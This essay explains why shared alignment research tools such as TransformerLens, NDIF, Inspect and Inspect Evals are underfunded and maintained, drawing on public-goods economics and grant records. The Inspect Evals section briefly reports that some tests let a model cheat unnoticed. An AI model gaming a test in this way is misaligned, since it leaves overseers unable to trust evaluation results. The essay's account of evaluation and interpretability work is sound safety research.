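# Why shared alignment research tooling is underprovided and how other sciences fixed it

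## What shared alignment tools are and who provides them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of this work relies on software and data that the researchers did not make themselves. A doctoral student studying how a language model recalls a fact might install a free library that reads the model's internal state. A government team might use a free testing program to check a new model's advice on computer security. Shared tooling means the software, test collections and datasets that many research groups use and no single group needs to own.

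Many groups use shared alignment tools, but few fund or maintain them, and few people build careers on them. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether this amounts to a real shortage. Astronomy, structural biology and several other sciences have had the same problem with their software and archives, and their remedies offer evidence about what might work for alignment.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

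A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces new lists. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the model uses the last of them to compute how likely each possible next word is. An interpretability library is software that lets researchers read and change activations to work out how the model reached its answer. A popular one is TransformerLens, which the researcher Neel Nanda created in 2022.

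*The Hook System*, a page of the TransformerLens manual, explains that the library places "hook points" at named positions throughout the model. With no function attached, a hook point passes its input on unchanged. A researcher can attach a function that receives the activation whenever the model runs.

The main command for reading activations is `run_with_cache`, which runs the model on a piece of text and returns the output together with every activation, labeled with the name of its position. To change an activation, the researcher uses `run_with_hooks` and supplies a position and a function whose return value replaces the original activation. The manual's example zeroes the output of one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. If the model still gives the same answer, the head was probably not needed for it, though other heads may have compensated.

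Activation patching combines the two commands. The researcher saves an activation from one sentence and inserts it into a run on another. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give an example in *NNsight and NDIF*, using a different library but the same principle. Given "The Louvre is located in the city of", the model continues with "Paris". They replaced the early-layer activation at "Louvre" with the one at "Colosseum" from a parallel sentence. The model then answered "Rome", which suggests that later layers use the activation at that position to identify the landmark.

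TransformerLens normally runs on researchers' own hardware, which limits the size of the models they can study. A model with 530 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory just to load. To get around this limit, researchers can write an experiment on their own computers with NNsight, a library from a team at Northeastern University in Boston. The experiment then runs on a large model already loaded in memory on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a set of shared servers that the same team runs.

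Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher forces three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to a high value to see how the model continues the words "The truth is the". The researcher writes this in a few lines of ordinary code. Instead of running the code immediately, NNsight records each operation as a node in an "intervention graph", which also records where values are taken out of the model and where they are put back. Setting `remote=True` sends the finished graph to NDIF, where a scheduler passes it to a machine that already has the model loaded. The machine runs the researcher's operations in between the model's own, and the model's next word is "lie". NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

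The design prevents an experiment from taking a value from late in a run and feeding it back into an earlier step that the value depends on, because the calculation would then be circular. Otherwise, researchers can do nearly everything on the servers that they could do on a private machine. NDIF's saving comes from running many people's experiments, some lasting a fraction of a second, through one shared copy of the model. An ordinary supercomputing centre gives each researcher whole machines for a time, and each must load a separate copy.

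It is unclear how badly researchers need this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives about 25%. Much more capable open models were available by then, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to engineering and hardware. That is plausible, but the figure includes both researchers who couldn't use a large model and researchers who didn't want to. In the TransformerLens README, the introductory page that comes with the code, Nanda says one attraction of the field is that many important problems need only a small model.

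### Running a test

An evaluation harness is software that runs a set of tests on a model in a repeatable way and scores the results. Inspect, a harness created by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), works with models from many companies. A test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of questions, a "solver" that gets the model's answer to each question, and a "scorer" that grades the answers.

UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a short test of security advice. One entry in its dataset pairs a question about how to store passwords for a login system with a reference answer, which is to use strong hashing algorithms with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. The solver instructs the model to reply briefly, as a computer security expert would, then sends the question and collects the reply. The scorer uses a language model to judge whether the reply agrees with the reference answer, because a good reply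 could be worded too differently for simple text matching to work.

Inspect then writes a log with the question, the reference answer, the reply, the score and the timing. A researcher can read the log in a browser, or load it as a table and compare models. To test another model, the researcher changes only the model's name in the command. More complex tests have the same structure. In one, the solver is an agent that searches for hidden text in an isolated Linux machine, and the scorer checks whether the agent submitted the right text.

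The common log format is useful in itself because other groups can build on it. Docent, a program from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce for examining the behaviour of AI agents, imports Inspect logs directly, according to Transluce's *Inspect* page. But users of a common tool also share its defaults. In the security example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader. An expert will notice this and choose a different model, but a hurried user may not, and self-grading then affects the results of everyone who kept the default.

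Inspect Evals is a shared collection of tests to run in a harness. AISI launched it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. JJ Allaire of AISI explained at the launch that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same published tests, so they duplicated work and nobody outside checked it. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, he described dozens of tests, in fields from mathematics to cybersecurity, that anyone could run with a single command, and invited outsiders to add more.

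By May 2026, Inspect Evals had narrowed its invitation and accepted code only from contributors it had approved in advance. Everyone else can report faults or list a test in a register that points to code kept elsewhere. A register takes less work to run than a collection because whoever wrote a test continues to maintain it, but it provides less of the outside checking that was a reason for having a collection.

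### Trained parts that others can reuse

Some shared tools are finished products of training, of which the best known are sparse autoencoders. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few recognisable ingredients. In symbols, it approximates an activation x as

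x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, the d's are fixed directions learned in training, and the f's state how strongly each direction is present. The number of directions, n, is usually far larger than the number of neurons, but training penalises the network for using many at once, so for any given word nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers call the directions features. They then look at the texts in which a feature is strongly active and try to say what it stands for, perhaps a programming language or the name of a city. The labels are interpretations, and some features never get a convincing one.

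Training these networks for every layer of a large model takes a lot of computing, so it makes sense for one group to do it and publish the result. Google DeepMind has done this for its open Gemma models under the name Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia is a website where people browse and test features without writing code. Neuronpedia (2026) reported on the second version, Gemma Scope 2, and announced collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF.

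Circuit-tracer, an open-source program that grew out of Anthropic's research, shows how features affect one another. It uses transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders and learn to predict a layer's output from its input using a few features. The program replaces the layers with their transcoders, runs a prompt, and calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. It then drops the weak links and draws the rest as a graph. A researcher can test the graph by suppressing a feature in the real model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote circuit-tracer with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia.

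### Why a tool decays

Maintenance is the work that keeps a released tool usable: fixing bugs, reviewing code that others contribute, updating dependencies (the outside software a tool relies on) and answering users. A maintainer is a person responsible for this work on a given tool. Software doesn't wear out, but it needs maintenance because everything around it changes.

UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. Several fix problems caused by changes outside Inspect. Inspect reaches commercial models through small packages that the AI companies publish, and version 2.0 of Anthropic's package broke Inspect's connection to Anthropic's models. Requests to the search company Perplexity failed after it moved its models to a new interface. Other entries add support for newly released models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1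 Terra. Without these releases, an Inspect user with up-to-date packages would have been unable to reach some models and would have lacked proper support for others.

Those failures are at least visible, but the same month's entries also include errors that produce a normal-looking number. Two scorers gave full marks whenever cleaning up the reference answer left nothing to compare. A blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the options after it, so that the letter recorded as correct matched the wrong answer. When a user ran several models from the Hugging Face library at the same time, requests meant for one model could go to another. None of these errors causes a crash, so someone has to doubt a result that looks fine and trace it back through the code. Users with a paper to finish have little reason to do that for everybody else.

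TransformerLens is an example of a tool that decayed over years. In its early versions, someone had to rewrite each new model design inside the library, rather than run the model's original code, so that hook points had the same names in every model. Jonah Larson, now the primary maintainer, calls this a beautiful design in theory, but *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that in practice support for new models lagged behind the field and requests for particular models piled up. Any difference between the rewritten model and the original was also a possible source of error, so a researcher could have published a finding that was true of the rewritten model but not of the original.

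Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the original code and wraps it in an adapter that supplies the hook points. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 individual models, up from roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0. The redesign took more than a year and left some work to users. The old loader adjusted a model's parameters by default to simplify certain analyses. The new one doesn't, so a researcher who switches loaders can get different numbers from the same analysis unless they turn on a compatibility setting, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. At its release, the new loader also lacked the old one's option to spread a model over several processors.

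The trained components of a tool become outdated faster than its code. A sparse autoencoder is trained for a particular model, so when researchers move to a newer model, someone has to pay to train a new autoencoder.

### Who provides the tools

No single kind of organisation supplies all this.

| Tool | What it provides | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Interpretability library | Individual maintainers, with grant support in 2025 |
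| NNsight and NDIF | Remote experiments on large models | A university project with federal funding |
| Inspect | Evaluation harness | A British government institute |
| Inspect Evals | Test collection | The same institute, with nonprofit partners |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Trained sparse autoencoders | An AI company |
| Circuit-tracer | Graphs of how features interact | Fellows at an AI company, with an outside research group |
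| Docent | Analysis of agent behaviour | A nonprofit laboratory |

The table doesn't show how much these tools differ in how secure their support is. Nanda started TransformerLens because he was frustrated by the free tools available after he left Anthropic's interpretability team to work independently. Its core features follow Garcon, a tool Anthropic built for its own staff. Bryce Meyer later maintained the library, funded in 2025 by donors on Manifund, a website where people fund projects directly. When Meyer needed to step back, Larson, a former colleague who had begun contributing the previous autumn, took over in February 2026. The handover worked, but it depended on Meyer happening to know a willing engineer.

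NDIF has firmer support. Its website names the US National Science Foundation (NSF) as its funder and lists, alongside the professors in charge, a principal software engineer and two research software engineers, whose job is to build and maintain research software. NSF announced a grant of $9 million, which comes in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, shows that NSF had committed $1.6 million at the outset and $6.2 million by August 2025. The award runs from May 2024 to the end of April 2028, so even NDIF, the best funded of the academic tools, has a known income for less than a year and a half from now. If the full $9 million arrives, it will average about $2.25 million a year, which has to cover a national training programme as well as the software and the service. The processors belong to a supercomputing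 centre at the University of Illinois, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* adds that NDIF draws on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal scheme that gives researchers computing time.

National funding also limits access by country. NNsight is free to anyone, but the servers are open only to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tested a European counterpart for six weeks in 2025. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team set it up from NDIF's published guide on eight graphics processors and admitted 16 of 29 applicants. By the last week it was handling over 700 requests on its busiest day, with some freezes and crashes. One model of 70 billion parameters occupied five of the eight processors, and the system could not use their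 spare memory for other models. The software was easy to copy, but a permanent European service would need more hardware and staff than a pilot within a master's programme could supply.

### The question in dispute

TransformerLens is what economists call a public good: one person's use does not use it up, and people cannot easily be excluded from using it. A thousand people can download the library without leaving less of it for anyone else, and its open licence lets them do so for free. Free riding means using a shared good while leaving others to fund or maintain it. A student who installs a free library and never thinks about who repairs it is free riding, even without any bad intent.

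The label "public good" fits some of the tools better than others. One user's time on NDIF's processors leaves less for others, and NDIF can refuse an account. Maintainers' time is limited too, since an hour spent on one user's bug report can't be spent on another's. The code can be a public good while the work that keeps it running is scarce, and the argument that tooling is underprovided is mostly about that work.

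People disagree about why tools with so many users have so few people to pay for and maintain them. Some think no one has a reason to pay, because each user benefits whether or not they contribute. Others think the problem is that universities and laboratories reward papers, so a researcher who spends a year on software falls behind one who spends it on publications. A third view is that companies control both the tools others need and the most capable models, so outsiders must work with whatever the companies release. A fourth is that little is missing, because governments, companies and donors already provide good free tools and the remaining gaps are small.

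## The view that no one has a reason to pay

A laboratory that gives £10,000 towards the upkeep of TransformerLens gets a slightly better library, and so does every laboratory that gave nothing. The donor pays the full amount but receives only a fraction of the benefit. When every user faces this, the library can receive far less money than it is worth to them all, even if nobody behaves badly or misjudges its value. Economists originally developed this argument for goods such as lighthouses and national defence.

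### How much maintenance is enough

In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a group ought to buy. Only one person can eat a given loaf of bread, so a buyer compares the price of another loaf with what it is worth to that buyer. A repair to a library benefits everyone who uses it, so the right comparison is between the cost of a little more repair and its value to all the users added together. The group should go on buying until

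MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB is the marginal benefit to one user (what one more unit of repair is worth to that user) and MC is the marginal cost (what that unit costs to supply).

Samuelson's condition describes what a group should do. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked what happens when each member decides for itself. If every member's stake is small, no member gains enough to justify paying, and the group may get nothing. A group with one very large member does better, because that member may gain enough to pay the whole bill. But it considers only its own benefit, so it pays for less than would be best for the group, and it funds the work it needs itself.

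An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Ten organisations use the same evaluation harness, one of them far more than the others. A maintenance engineer costs £80,000 a year. Each additional engineer is worth less than the one before, because engineers fix the worst faults first.

| Engineer | Worth to the largest user | Worth to each of the nine others | Worth to all ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
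| First | £120,000 | £20,000 | £300,000 | £80,000 |
| Second | £60,000 | £12,000 | £168,000 | £80,000 |
| Third | £30,000 | £8,000 | £102,000 | £80,000 |
| Fourth | £10,000 | £4,000 | £46,000 | £80,000 |

Engineers cost £80,000 each, and the ten users together should hire three, since the third is worth £102,000 to them and the fourth only £46,000. Acting alone, the largest user hires one, because a second would bring it only £60,000. None of the others hires anybody. The nine small users get £180,000 of benefit without paying, while the largest gains £40,000 after paying for the engineer, a pattern Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. The group loses £110,000 a year in net benefit, £88,000 from not having the second engineer and £22,000 from not having the third.

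The ten could agree to fund a second engineer. The largest user would pay up to £60,000, and two of the others could cover the remaining £20,000 at no more than £12,000 each. A third engineer is harder to fund. The largest user would pay at most £30,000, so at least seven of the nine others would have to contribute, and each would rather be one of the two who don't. Each also has a reason to understate what the work is worth to it, since that would reduce its share of the bill. Samuelson also saw this problem, and thought no ordinary market could get people to reveal the true values.

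The example also shows that the word "underprovided" can easily mislead. Three engineers is the right number for the harness, even if nine of its ten users still pay nothing. A real tool is short of maintenance only if the next engineer would be worth more than the salary. Nobody has measured that for an alignment tool. The closest substitute is a record of what maintainers asked for, what they got and what went wrong.

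### The Inspect Evals shortfall

Inspect Evals has an unusually detailed record of this kind. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact, which had run the collection under contract to UK AISI since January, appealed for $50,000 in bridge funding, a short grant to keep a project running until it finds longer funding. It had asked AISI to increase its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but the new contract paid for 1.2. AISI's budget was tight, and the contract now had to include 20% value added tax, which returned part of the money to the British government.

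The team aimed to send a first reply to a code contribution or bug report within three days, and each later reply to a contributor within 24 hours. It estimated from past data that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering, and it expected to have fewer than 45. These are apparently weekly figures, since 1.2 full-time people work about 45 hours a week. The estimate did not include time for urgent requests or growing demand. Sixty-eight hours a week is about 1.8 FTE, and the rest of the 3.0 FTE would have gone to improving the tests themselves.

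Those improvements mattered to users. Arcadia Impact had interviewed more than a dozen evaluation researchers and engineers, then collected detailed comments from six people at AISI and two at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some tests crashed, and others had faults that gave no warning, such as a badly configured tool or a model that cheated unnoticed. Users did not fully trust the code, so they ran their own checks before relying on it. If eight organisations each check the same test, they pay eight times for work that one engineer could do once, which is the kind of waste that Samuelson's condition implies.

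The case looks much like the invented example. AISI comes closest to being the largest user. It helped launch the collection and pays for it, and its staff wrote five of the eight supporting statements in the appeal. Arcadia Impact also lists METR (an independent evaluator of AI models), the research organisation RAND and CAISI as users, but AISI provided the only income in Arcadia's budget for that autumn. CAISI even based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on the Inspect Evals copy.

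However, AISI cut its support because of its budget and a tax rule, so the cut is little evidence of how much it valued another engineer. Other users also gave something back. Art O'Cathain, an engineer at AISI, said that bug reports and requests from the collection's users had helped guide the development of Inspect. Outsiders contributed code too, but someone had to review every contribution, so more contributors meant more maintenance work.

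An appeal for money is bound to stress the shortage, and the evidence about slow replies is mixed. Arcadia Impact reported that users found slow responses a significant problem, but Jay Chooi, a contributor it quoted, said reviews usually came within 24 hours. Some of the shortage was only forecast to happen once the hours fell.

Three donors prevented that, at least for a while. Manifund gives chosen experts, called regrantors, a budget to award on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records that in October 2025 Ryan Kidd and Neel Nanda gave Inspect Evals $20,000 each and Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000. Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, wrote that the project was clearly valuable enough for a big funder to give it hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take it on in the longer term.

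Donors paid the whole sum quickly, which the strictest free-rider argument would not predict. But the money brought the budget to £90,000 for only September to November. At that rate, a team of three FTE costs about £360,000 a year. Manifund lists no further regrant to Inspect Evals up to June 2026, though AISI or a private donor may have given money that Manifund doesn't record. By May the project had stopped taking code from unapproved contributors, possibly in part because it had too few reviewers.

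### TransformerLens, grant by grant

Inspect Evals had a government contract, but TransformerLens has relied on small grants from several sources. The earliest known source is the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations and made mostly small awards. EA Funds, which ran the fund, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or an average of roughly $43,000.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
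|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as spring 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Six months of Bryce Meyer's work on open-source interpretability tools |
| July 2025 | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | $13,000 | Two months' work by Meyer and a junior colleague |
| July 2025 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | $3,000 | Continued support |
| August 2025 | Austin Chen, through Manifund | $2,000 | Continued support |
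| Around early 2026 | Not named | Not stated | Full-time development to the end of the year |

The spring 2023 date for the $50,000 grant is doubtful. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes becoming the part-time primary maintainer in April 2024, after about nine months of serious involvement in AI safety.

Meyer's account is also good evidence that the library had been short of maintenance. Contributors had sent in code changes that nobody had reviewed, and many had been waiting for quite some time. In Meyer's first month in charge, the project dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people, including support for newer models such as Llama 3. Volunteers had already done most of the work, but users could not benefit until somebody had time to check and accept it. With a backlog like that, a few more hours of a maintainer's time are probably worth much more than they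 cost.

Meyer hoped to work on the library full time for at least a year. By the summer of 2025, Meyer was asking on Manifund for $13,000 to cover two months, including $3,000 for a contributor Meyer mentored. A total of $30,000 would have supported the library for the rest of the year, and the regrantors gave $18,000. Most of it came from Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply. Nanda declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library, and he noted that several of his own projects would benefit. Olson would have expected the money to come from someone with an unusually large stake.

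There were far more potential payers. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, a supporter of the appeal, pointed out that more than 500 public code projects depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR, Apollo Research and the safety group Redwood Research. $30,000 is trivial for Meta and probably for some of the others. If the library is worth more than that to even one of them, Olson's argument implies that it should pay. Perhaps the library isn't worth that much to any single user, nobody with a budget heard about the bill, or each expected somebody else to pay.

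The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this kind of standoff the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose a bill costs c, and each of n users would gain v if anyone paid it, with v greater than c. Any one of them would rather pay than see the tool decay, but would most like another user to pay. If they cannot coordinate and all behave alike, then in equilibrium the probability that nobody pays is

(c/v)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

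If paying a $30,000 bill is worth $60,000 to each user, the chance that no one pays is 25% with two users and about 46% with ten. Adding users who could afford the bill makes it less likely that any of them pays. Real users differ in what they gain and can talk to one another, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. But they show that a small unpaid bill is weak evidence that a tool has little value.

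In a later update, Meyer reported that full-time development was funded to the end of the year, but did not name the source. The update appears to date from early 2026, in which case the funding runs out this month.

### Seven months' work for two months' pay

Anthony Duong, a software engineer who had worked on several interpretability tools, asked Manifund's regrantors for money to work full time on Inspect. Hobbhahn gave $10,000 in August 2025 and another $10,000 in September, the second to cover one month while they looked for longer-term funding. That funding did not arrive, but Duong kept working, for seven months in total, five of them unpaid.

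Over that time the maintainers accepted 56 of Duong's code contributions, 28 to Inspect itself, 25 to Inspect Evals and three to related packages. They included support for new kinds of AI agent and a way to correct scores after a test had run. Meridian Labs, which also builds extensions for Inspect, based one of its packages and part of another on Duong's work. Duong then asked for a third $10,000. Up to June 2026, Manifund lists only the first two grants.

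Duong put the industry salary that the grants were meant to replace at about $15,000 a month. At that rate, seven months of work would have cost $105,000, so users of Inspect received about $85,000 worth of work free. Duong also benefited from the work, and the stated aims included building "career capital" and finding out whether the job was a good fit. Personal benefits like these are one reason free software exists. But they are a poor basis for maintenance, because they tend to shrink once a person has learned the job and built a reputation, while the software still needs bug fixes.

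### If there is so much money, why is there a shortage?

AI safety has some very large donors. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts it on track for $2 billion in 2026. Much of that money goes to causes other than AI safety. According to EA Funds, Coefficient has committed $1 billion for 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which focuses on global health.

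The funding that does go to AI safety is still much larger than the sums above. Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025, as Smith reports. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a research organisation that had merged with another group, Timaeus, according to Manifund. That grant is about 1,800 times the total regranted to Inspect Evals, TransformerLens and Duong between April 2025 and June 2026, which was $88,000.

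More money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the donors could give about $40 billion a year if they spend a tenth of it annually.

Those billions are for all causes, and Berger admitted having basically no idea how much would pass through Coefficient. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' own valuations. If the companies' share prices fell, funding for the tools outsiders use to test their models could fall too.

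All this makes it hard to argue that donors cannot afford the maintenance. The bills may still go unpaid, because a large funder has several reasons to overlook them.

One is the cost of investigating a grant. Suppose a foundation spends $8,000 of staff time on this, whatever the grant's size. That is 16% of a $50,000 request and 0.005% of a $160 million one. The $8,000 is invented, but some such cost is unavoidable. EA Funds reports from experience that many institutional funders do not make grants of around $25,000, and that at their scale it is rarely practical to assess small requests or to reply within weeks. Speed matters for bridge funding. *The commons without the tragedy*, a page by the new funding platform Lightcone Commons, puts the average wait for a charitable grant at more than six months, while Arcadia Impact's shortfall covered three months.

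Small funders have therefore done much of this work. Manifund says that Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500 in July 2023, and that a $25,000 grant the same month supported Joseph Bloom, who went on to release SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders. Both grants look like bargains now. Both also went to starting something new, which is mostly what small funders look for. EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund, and its announced successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will back mainly early-stage projects with grants typically below $150,000. An established organisation with a new project can apply, so a redesign like TransformerLens 3.0 might qualify, but a year of answering bug reports is a less obvious fit. A tool in its fourth year can therefore have trouble finding funding, because it may be too small for large funders and small funders mostly want new projects.

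The value of infrastructure is also hard to judge. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a $99,330 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to a group that maintained about 15 websites and other online resources for people interested in AI safety. One fund manager, Oliver Habryka, was not especially enthusiastic about any single project in the bundle, but thought that good infrastructure often helps a lot in diffuse ways that are hard to see. Two others who studied the proposal doubted that it met the fund's standard, but it passed on a vote. Maintainers of research software have the same difficulty, because the benefit of their work is spread over hundreds of users, few of whom would think to mention it.

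A less flattering explanation is that funders knew about the tools and preferred to fund other things. Manifund's regrantors gave away $2.0 million in the 15 months to June 2026. About 4% of it went to Inspect Evals, TransformerLens and Duong together, less than the $100,000 they gave to a feature film about humanity gradually losing power to AI. Nanda, who praised both tools, gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for superintelligent AI. The grant records don't show whether the regrantors were right about where their next dollar would do the most good or held back because they thought someone richer should pay for maintenance.

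### Splitting the bill

If donors hold back because each hopes another will pay, a rule for sharing costs might help. Lightcone Commons, which opened in mid-2026, is an attempt at one. Habryka runs it through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. According to Lightcone Commons, donors want to be the last to fund a project, because if others cover it they can spend their own money on things that only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to get into a good company first because early money buys more of it.

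Each donor on the platform either ranks projects and states how much it would give each one before moving to the next, or lets paid evaluators decide. When several donors want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose one donor is giving $10 million overall and would fund a tool up to a total of $100,000, while another is giving $5 million and would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger donor pays about $66,700 and the smaller about $33,300. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

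The rule removes much of the haggling, but not the problem that Samuelson identified. If the larger donor leaves the tool off its list, the smaller one pays the full $150,000, and the larger donor has $66,700 more for its private favourites. The platform makes this harder to do unnoticed. Donors can see nearly all the evaluations and change their allocations in response to one another, and a round closes only when everyone has approved the result. Rounds are meant to take place every three months, so donors also expect to meet again. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, added an incentive by offering $10 million to the first round if others put in $10 million.

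Two of the platform's features could be useful for paying maintenance bills. It imports applications from Manifund, so an appeal like Arcadia Impact's could reach large donors without a separate application to each. It also lets a donor give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person advances $10,000 to a project and the project is then awarded money in the next round, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the budget. If this had existed in September 2025, Hobbhahn could have paid for Duong's second month and might have gotten the money back to use again.

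The fees, however, give evaluators a reason to favour large grants. Donors pay a fee of 5% on top of each grant, and 2 of those 5 percentage points go to the evaluator who recommended it. An evaluator therefore earns $1,000 for recommending a $50,000 maintenance grant and $20,000 for recommending a $1 million research programme, though the smaller grant may take just as long to investigate.

Lightcone Commons expected its first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and the donors have since settled the grants. Even if tools did well in that round, the platform divides costs only among philanthropists. It does not include the laboratories, companies and government institutes that use the tools, and they are the ones who know what another engineer would be worth.

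## The view that tool builders get too little credit

The second explanation for the shortage is that too few capable people want to maintain tools, because research careers reward new findings and a year of fixing bugs produces none. On this view, tools stay unfinished even when donors and users agree to pay for a maintainer.

Smith, Niemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS)*, describe a "one-dimensional credit model" in which a researcher's career success depends largely on articles and their citations. A postdoc who answered the informal survey *Software Use in Astronomy* (2015) wrote that hiring by paper count often pushes excellent developers from science into industry. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that in machine learning, hiring and tenure committees undervalue datasets and infrastructure, which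 can stay useful for decades, while newer models soon replace most older ones.

The people making these complaints build software and datasets themselves, and few professions think they get enough credit, so a better test than their complaints is what happens when a project gets funding. If only money is missing, a grant should be enough to get the work done. If career prospects are the obstacle, a project with a grant may still struggle to find suitable people who will stay. Astropy, a shared software library that most astronomers use, allows this test because it had almost no money of its own for years, then had grants for several years.

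### First release and the third year

A doctoral student who writes an interpretability library benefits a lot from its first release, because it speeds up the student's own experiments and can become a paper and a thesis chapter. Supervisors may like the arrangement too. *Petabytes to Science* (2019), a report on astronomy's growing volumes of data, mocks grant-holders who assume that a student will build their data-processing software while working toward a thesis.

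By the third year, the student is finishing the thesis or has left, and the next job depends on new papers. Answering a stranger's bug report mostly helps the stranger, and if the student stops answering, the original paper still counts in full. *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (2019) identifies this as a recurring type of research code, which researchers develop in private, publish openly and abandon after the paper comes out.

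Someone who builds a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) has an even stronger reason to concentrate on the release. Other researchers will cite the benchmark's paper whenever they report a score, but the code only has to work well enough to produce the paper's own results. By the third year, the best models may get nearly everything right, and the benchmark's creator may be working on a harder test. Fixing a bug in the old one could also change scores that other people have already published. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing a similar pattern elsewhere in AI, where developers gather around a new open model and soon leave for newer ones.

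A company engineer depends less on papers. The employer pays a salary in both years, and a popular release brings the company attention and perhaps job applicants. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024), which reports maintainers' views, describes paid work as normal on large and critical projects. Some companies let staff spend part of their time on a project the company uses. The engineer's position in the third year therefore depends on whether the employer still uses the tool. If the company has switched to an internal replacement, a manager has little reason to approve time for solving outsiders' problems.

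The student and the benchmark author get credit for a paper once, but the work recurs every year. More credit for the paper would give them more reason to make a first release, but no more reason to keep working on it in the third year.

### What reaches Inspect Evals

The maintainers of Inspect Evals see the results of these incentives when they rewrite other people's published tests to run in Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of this work on more than 70 tests. Papers often left out parts of the method, some of the accompanying code had bugs, and many test authors had not published the exact model settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

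To check a new version, a contributor runs leading models on it and compares the scores with the published ones. If they differ by more than 5%, which is fairly common, someone has to work out whether the fault is in the new code, the old code or a setting that nobody wrote down.

Contributors run the whole test when they can, but because of the cost they often run a random subset, capped at $100 or at 10–20% of the questions. This makes the check much weaker. Suppose a model's published score is 60%, the subset has 100 questions, and 5% means five percentage points. Chance alone would put a faithful copy outside the 5% limit about a quarter of the time, and a faulty copy that lowered the model's true score to 55% would pass about half the time. The manual checks also have to be repeated whenever the code changes.

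These findings fit the career argument but don't prove it. Abbas and colleagues examined the code, not the programmers' motives, and researchers can write bad code because they are rushed or inexperienced, even when they would get full credit for good code.

Volunteers do much of the rewriting in groups that work for five weeks, each with a technical project manager overseeing five to ten engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer writes a plan that sets out what the test covers, how it scores answers and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer review the plan before any coding starts. Volunteers then write a draft, check one another's work in pairs, and submit the finished code with a report of the scores it produced. Outside these groups, the maintainers post requests for particular tests and help anyone who takes one on.

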